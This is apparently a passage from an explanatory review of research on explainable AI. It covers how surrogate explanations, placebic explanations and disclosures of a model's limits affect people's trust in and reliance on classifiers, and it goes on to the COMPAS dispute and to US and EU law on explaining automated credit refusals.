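The researchers checked the highlights by deleting all the other words and running the classifier again. It gave the same label as before at least 97% of the time with the influential words and 72% to 77% of the time with the random words, so even random highlights contained some information about the prediction.

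The 286 valid participants were split into nine groups of about 32. The table shows their average score on a trust questionnaire and the share of opportunities in which they gave up a correct answer to follow the classifier's wrong one.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Stated trust | Followed the classifier's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | Influential | 2.7 | 0.36 |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 0.17 |
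| 97% | None | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| 76% | Influential | 2.6 | 0.12 |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 0.13 |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 0.11 |
| 3% | Influential | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 0.09 |

The classifier's accuracy had the largest effect on stated trust, and no explanation led people to trust the worst classifier. This is encouraging, but the task made bad predictions unusually easy to spot. Most people can tell whether a tweet is offensive, so the worst classifier contradicted them on almost every tweet. A loan officer can't easily tell who will repay, and would find it much harder to recognise a bad model.

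Stated trust in the best classifier did not match reliance on it. People who saw no highlights reported the most trust but rarely followed its errors (0.06), while those who saw the influential words reported less trust and followed its errors six times as often (0.36). However, the classifier made so few mistakes that each person had about one chance to follow one, so these figures correspond to roughly two people and eleven people. Papenmeier and colleagues describe their measure of reliance as ambiguous and highly variable.

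Highlighting random words significantly lowered stated trust in the 76% classifier, while highlighting the influential words did not. People therefore sometimes notice a bad explanation, at least when the model also makes visible mistakes. But random words often look like nonsense, whereas the misleading bail surrogates looked sensible. Papenmeier and colleagues say future research should test whether people also accept explanations that look meaningful but are not faithful, and the bail experiment suggests that they do.

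People who judge explanations by whether they make sense can also trust a good model too little. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. If a model reaches correct answers in an unfamiliar way, people might therefore trust it less when they are given a faithful explanation than when they are given a plausible but false one.

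### Explanations with no content

A 1978 psychology experiment suggests that people may accept a reason without paying much attention to its content. Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone go first. For a small job, 60% agreed when they heard no reason, 94% when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% when the person said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

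Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran a similar experiment with a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read about calories and nutritional values, and saw how certain the app was.

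| Explanation | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Chose the salad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Empty | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference between no salads and four could be due to chance in groups this small. Also, one of the supposedly empty explanations promised that the user would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal, and people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have been responding to the promise rather than to the presence of an explanation.

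Later results on empty explanations are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which empty explanations raised trust only if people thought a human had written them, and another in which they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. Their effect may also depend on the stakes. In the photocopier experiment, a real reason worked better than an empty one when the favour was larger. A judge deciding on bail might therefore read an explanation more critically than someone choosing lunch, but Eiband and colleagues tested only a low-risk decision.

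*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that sounded informative but had no basis in any model. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw the predictions of a supposed AI that was right half the time. For half of them, each prediction came with a fluent explanation that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

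Fewer people followed the AI when they saw these explanations, yet they reported trusting it more. The evidence for both findings is weak. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. Before seeing any predictions, the group with explanations had also spent longer on their own guesses and got more of them right, so they may have been more careful people. Still, this is another experiment in which stated trust and reliance moved in opposite directions.

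### Wrong scores with reasons attached

An explanation could help people catch a wrong prediction by giving a reason they can see is false. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which this should have been possible. 218 people rated six job applicants from 0 to 100. They read each applicant's CV and saw a suitability score from an algorithm. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

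Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed English skills lowering an applicant's score, although the CV listed fluent English. Participants could have found the mistake by comparing the chart with the CV.

Participants noticed that something was wrong with the inaccurate scores. Their own ratings differed from those scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate ones, and they reported trusting the inaccurate scores less. But people who saw a chart gave ratings closer to the inaccurate scores than people who did not. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate.

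The charts also made people feel they understood the algorithm better, but had almost no effect on their stated trust. An experimenter who used only a trust questionnaire would have missed the harm. The effect on ratings was fairly small, though, and Hunsicker and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis after their main prediction failed. They had expected the charts to make inaccurate scores more surprising.

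An explanation that includes reasons against an answer may reduce false trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was lowest when participants saw points both for and against a language model's answer, but 40.9% of the answers they accepted were still wrong.

### Telling people about a model's limits

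If people cannot discover a model's weaknesses from an explanation, the model's provider could describe them in advance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, with 418 people in the UK and an AI that looks for skin cancer. Each person evaluated 15 predictions, which each came with a score for how likely the spot was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced it.

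Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. Some saw no examples, and others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same.

Ventura and colleagues then compared each person's trust with how well the AI had performed. Learning about the weakness made a difference only when compared with seeing no examples. This difference appeared in only some analyses of the ratings of individual predictions, and it did not hold up in the general trust questionnaire. Whether the examples showed the AI at its best or worst made no detectable difference.

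Experience didn't bring people's trust closer to the AI's performance either, which isn't very surprising, since participants never learned the true diagnoses. Most people can't tell from a photograph whether a spot is cancerous, so they could learn little from seeing 15 predictions. Users who received biopsy results might better learn how much to trust the AI.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual predictions and the AI's performance, while the introduction accounted for about 3%.

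This comparison is misleading, because the AI's performance also differed between the sets. If everyone rates their trust at 70%, and the AI is right 60% of the time in one set and 90% in another, trust is off by 10 points in the first set and 20 in the second, even though it was the same in both. The sets explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves and the introductions explained 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

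A warning may work better if it identifies a specific flaw. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) had people predict whether borrowers would repay on time, with help from a model that was biased against women. The model used gender directly for some participants and, for others, the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Some participants in each group also saw how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

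These explanations helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used university. The explanations correctly showed that the model used university, but people didn't connect it with gender. A faithful surrogate could fail in the same way if it showed a regulator that the lender used postcodes but not that postcodes were closely related to race.

After ten borrowers, the researchers told everyone that the model was biased and told some people which universities were associated with women. In the university version, learning both facts made people more likely to recognise the unfairness, and they predicted repayment for more of the disadvantaged borrowers. The explanations alone had led people to make less fair decisions, even when they noticed the bias.

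Everyone received the disclosure halfway through, so some of the change could be due to practice. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted once they were told about bias. Still, Goyal and colleagues gave people information they could use on the next case, whereas the students in the bail experiment were given a warning and had to work out what might be wrong.

### When people catch a bad model

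The clearest example of an explanation lowering unwarranted trust comes from the researchers who introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new photographs, it labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled images as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right. The other two were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of each image that had influenced the prediction.

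| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some students might have changed their minds just from looking at the photographs again. Asking the same question twice may also have hinted that something was wrong. But a second look alone seems unlikely to have led nearly everyone to mention the background. The students also had two advantages that many users lack. They knew that models can pick up accidental patterns in training data, and they could easily recognize that snow does not make an animal a wolf.

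The same researchers found that people without such training could choose the better of two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One was right 94.0% of the time on the standard test and the other 88.6%, but the first relied on accidental features such as message headers and the names of frequent authors. On a new collection of websites, its accuracy fell to 57.3%, while the other's was 69.0%. Online workers saw explanations of both classifiers side by side, and most picked the one that worked better on the websites, even though it had scored lower on the standard test.

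Comparing two models may be easier than judging one alone. In the grades experiment by Burkart and colleagues, where each person saw only one model, people relied as much on the worse model as on the better one. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to rate pairs of image classifiers. People trusted the better classifier more when they compared accuracy figures. A group of 100 also compared maps of where each classifier was uncertain, and again favoured the better one.

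Participants found the maps no more satisfying than the plain figures and did not trust them more as explanations. Newen and colleagues had told participants that a darker map meant a more certain classifier. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a clear sign of quality when someone explains it to them, which is easier than finding a flaw nobody has mentioned.

Overall, people caught bad models when they could check the predictions themselves or when an explanation showed them something they already knew was a flaw, but a misleading surrogate hides such flaws.

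None of these experiments let participants test the black box on cases they chose, such as two defendants who differ only in race, although the six law students who explored the bail model with MUSE came close. A larger experiment could show everyone the same misleading surrogate and let half of them change one fact about a defendant to see whether the black box's decision changes. It would also measure how many people think to change race when the surrogate leaves race out.

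## What surveys and real use show

In the experiments so far, researchers chose which model and explanation people would see. A hospital or lender has to make that choice itself, and may have to give up some accuracy to get a model that people can read. A surrogate is meant to avoid this tradeoff, because the black box still makes the predictions. Surveys of the public have mostly covered the tradeoff, so they can show whether people value explanations, but not whether a surrogate would satisfy them.

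### Accuracy or explanation?

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. They called an AI explainable if people could know and understand how it reached its decisions. In the first three studies, participants rated how important explainability was for many uses of AI, assuming the AI was accurate. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5. In a separate sample of 170 Americans, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs.

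People cared more about explanations when more was at stake. Another study described the same AI in different circumstances, such as allocating vaccines when they were plentiful or scarce. High stakes raised the average rating by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49. The AI's accuracy made little difference. When 261 people rated models that were 60% to 90% accurate, the average stayed at 3.72 or higher.

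Attitudes changed when explanations meant giving up accuracy. In the last two studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Both samples, of 112 and 1,344 Americans, preferred accuracy on average. They leaned slightly further towards it when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same situations in which people had said explanations mattered most.

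But the preference for accuracy was weak. Based on the published statistics, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 40% would favor explainability. The slider also presented an unrealistic tradeoff, since nobody would sell an AI that is not at all accurate. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have inflated the value of accuracy by defining it in terms of mistakes.

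In 2025, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people, most of them in the UK, to imagine choosing one of three AI systems for an organisation (*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*). One system was fully transparent and 75% accurate, one was partly transparent and 85% accurate, and one was opaque and 95% accurate. The published average and spread imply that about a third of the participants chose each system.

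These shares depended on the system's purpose. The table gives estimates from the study's statistical model for people who read about error rates and did not expect to justify their choice.

| Purpose | Transparent, 75% accurate | Partly transparent, 85% accurate | Opaque, 95% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing an eye disease | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 36% | 34% | 30% |
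| Hiring | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Credit scoring | 39% | 34% | 27% |

In the study by Hunsicker and colleagues, the share choosing the opaque system was 41% in medicine and 27% in hiring or credit scoring, a ratio of about 1.5. The researchers write that a choice favouring accuracy was 1.88 times as probable in medicine, but 1.88 is the ratio of the odds, not of the probabilities. Together, the system's purpose and the two other factors they varied explained only about 4% of the variation in choices, so people disagreed a great deal within each setting.

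*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* found a similar pattern among people who had longer to think. Two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days on the question. They favoured accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explanations at least as much. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that patients may not expect to understand a diagnosis even when a doctor explains it, whereas people expect reasons for losing a job or a loan.

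For credit scoring, nearly four in ten people would accept a system that makes five times as many errors in exchange for full transparency. Real lenders may have to give up much less accuracy, because in the comparisons on tabular data described earlier, the best interpretable models were on average almost as accurate as black boxes.

Hunsicker and colleagues also varied the wording, telling some participants that a system was 95% accurate and others that it was wrong 5% of the time. The wording had no significant effect on which system participants chose, but those who read about accuracy reported more trust in their choice, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. This extra trust was unwarranted because the systems were identical.

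None of these people went on to use the system they preferred, and even sincere preferences are a poor guide to whether people will rely on a system. In the apartment and bread-shop experiments, people who could see how a model worked followed it no more than others did, and sometimes less. The surveys also described AI whose actual workings people could understand. A surrogate that only matches the black box's outputs doesn't provide that, so a preference for explainable AI doesn't show that people want surrogates.

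### What data scientists do with explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two popular explanation tools and surveyed 197. One tool displayed an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other, SHAP, divides a black box's prediction among its features. One common version of SHAP fits a linear model to altered inputs, much as LIME does.

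The researchers studied whether the tools helped people find common problems with data and models, such as missing values. Data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some saw a tool's public availability as a reason to trust it. One of the tools displayed the model itself, so the approximations in surrogates can't be the only cause of these problems, and people can misread even an exact explanation.

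Practitioners sometimes get conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had run into such conflicts in their work. The researchers then compared six explanation methods, including LIME, and found that the methods often differed on which features mattered most.

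They also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Many used rules of thumb, such as choosing the explanation from their favourite method or the one that better matched their intuition. The second rule favours plausible explanations, and a misleading surrogate could easily produce one.

Anyone who can query the black box has the better option of testing the explanations directly. If one explanation gives applicant G's new job as the reason and another gives her debts, the data scientist can change each in turn and see whether the output changes. In the earlier example both mattered, and the explanations only seemed to conflict because each left one out.

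Both studies are several years old and interviewed few people. In the more recent sleep-scoring study, seven of eight professionals said they would adopt the system. This shows that experts can like explanations in their own work, but not that they would recognise a wrong one.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the COMPAS risk score. They had scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, but not the formula that produced them. Part of their analysis resembled a surrogate model. They fitted a regression to predict whether a person received a medium or high score, using race, age, sex, criminal record and whether the person later reoffended. With the other factors held constant, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score.

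ProPublica said this isolated the effect of race, so readers could easily conclude that COMPAS itself counted race against people. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that that conclusion doesn't follow, because COMPAS seems to depend on age in a way that ProPublica's analysis did not account for.

ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age groups, one of which ran from 25 to 45. Suppose a risk score depends only on age, and is 6 for everyone aged 26 and 3 for everyone aged 44. Suppose also that in this age group, 70% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants are 26, and the rest are 44. The average score is then 5.1 for Black defendants and 4.2 for white defendants. A regression that controls for age group instead of exact age would attribute the gap of 0.9 to race, although the score doesn't use race.

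Rudin, Wang and Coker estimated how COMPAS depends on age and subtracted that part from the scores. The result supports Rudin's earlier point that COMPAS may not depend on race directly, and it gives good reason to doubt the inference from ProPublica's regression. It does not prove what COMPAS does, because their reconstruction is also an outsider's estimate of a secret formula.

ProPublica has a strong reply, because its case did not depend on that regression. Its article said that race was not among the 137 questions behind the scores. Its best-known finding was that COMPAS's errors differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as lower risk. These figures compare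 scores with outcomes, so they do not depend on how COMPAS works.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. This can be true even when error rates differ between the two groups, because their overall rearrest rates differed. Rudin, Wang and Coker add that a model based only on age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. So unequal error rates are evidence about a model's effects, but they don't show which features it uses.

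Rudin and her co-authors mainly criticize the secrecy of Northpointe's scoring formula. They found many people with long criminal histories and low scores, which may mean that someone entered the wrong data. Defendants can't easily spot such a mistake if they don't know how the score works. If Northpointe had published the formula, journalists wouldn't have had to infer the role of race from a regression.

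### What US lenders must tell people they refuse

A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this duty also applies when lenders use black-box algorithms. They may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding their own model is no defence.

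In a footnote, the regulator noted that post-hoc explanations, including surrogates, only approximate a model. It did not ban surrogates, but said lenders must still be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

The CFPB withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. On the same day it withdrew a follow-up circular (CFPB, 2023) on whether lenders could use reasons from its sample forms that did not accurately explain the refusal. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the notice of withdrawal, under which the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" but the agency is not to rely on the guidance during its review.

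The underlying duty remains because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements the Act, and withdrawing a circular changes neither. The regulator amended Regulation B in 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes that took effect on 21 July, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal.

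Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which the CFPB quoted in 2022, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender must name every factor that was a principal reason, even a puzzling one such as the age of the applicant's car.

These rules require an explanation to be faithful, at least in the factors it names. A letter that used the income rule would break them, even with 90% fidelity, because the lender's black box had no income field. A LIME explanation limited to one component could also break them, because it would include G's new job but leave out her debts, which were arguably a principal reason too.

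In another respect, the rules require less than a surrogate provides. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so listing "time in current job" and "existing debts" might be enough, with no rule or formula. A surrogate could help the lender find the right factors, but the applicant would not need to see it.

Accurate reasons may also be less useful for challenging discrimination than they used to be. According to NCLC, the 2026 rule interprets the Act as not covering neutral practices that happen to disadvantage a protected group. On that reading, an applicant who learned that a lender relied on postcodes could not object under the Act merely because the practice hurt one ethnic group more than another.

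Some states are adding their own requirements. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must show customers all the data AI used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes. This would help an applicant whose file contained the wrong job history, but it would not tell her how much her job affected the decision.

### An Austrian phone contract

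The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay. When CK asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight.

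The court in Vienna that referred the case saw clear signs that this account was false. The information CK received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. The agency's explanation failed in the way a bad surrogate does, though nobody had fitted one here. It described a simple procedure that gave a different answer from the real one.

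Before the judgment, scholars disagreed about whether EU data protection law gave people a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) explicitly mentions explanation only in recital 71, part of its preamble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that recitals are not binding. The GDPR's operative text instead refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

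The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this phrase gives people a genuine right to an explanation when a decision is fully automated and affects them significantly. Even if its system is complicated, the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", and the person must be able to understand which of their data it used. The agency therefore had to explain how it reached its real assessment of CK, including why the result differed from the one it had sent her.

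An expert in Vienna had recommended giving CK the mathematical formula, along with her data, the value the agency had assigned to each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The judges decided that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

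The court did not discuss surrogates in its judgment, so it is unclear whether one could meet this standard. The income rule would surely fail here too. A surrogate that uses the right data could still be wrong about what would have changed the result, like the LIME surrogate that implied G only needed to stay in her job for a while. A lender could use such a surrogate to draft its letter but should run the black box before promising G anything.

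A surrogate that matches the black box on every input, such as a born-again tree, is a harder case. An applicant could use it to answer every "what if" question correctly, but the lender would have used a different procedure. The judges want explanations that are both short and true to the procedure. For a complex model, that requires leaving things out, but they did not say how much a company may leave out. A lender that used an interpretable model would mostly avoid this problem.

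CK also had little way to check what she was told. The expert had proposed giving her a list of scores that the agency calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, but the judges did not grant her direct access to such a list. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria cannot keep a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

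SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that a revised EU consumer credit directive has applied since 20 November 2026. The directive gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. More applicants should receive explanations, and lenders will have more reason to generate them cheaply.

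These duties don't show that applicants trust the explanations they receive. Lawmakers want people to be able to contest decisions, and a person who distrusts an explanation may have more reason to do so than one who finds it convincing. CK had grounds for suspicion because the agency's explanation indicated that she had good credit, yet the phone company had refused her. An equally false explanation that ended in a poor score would not have given her that clue.
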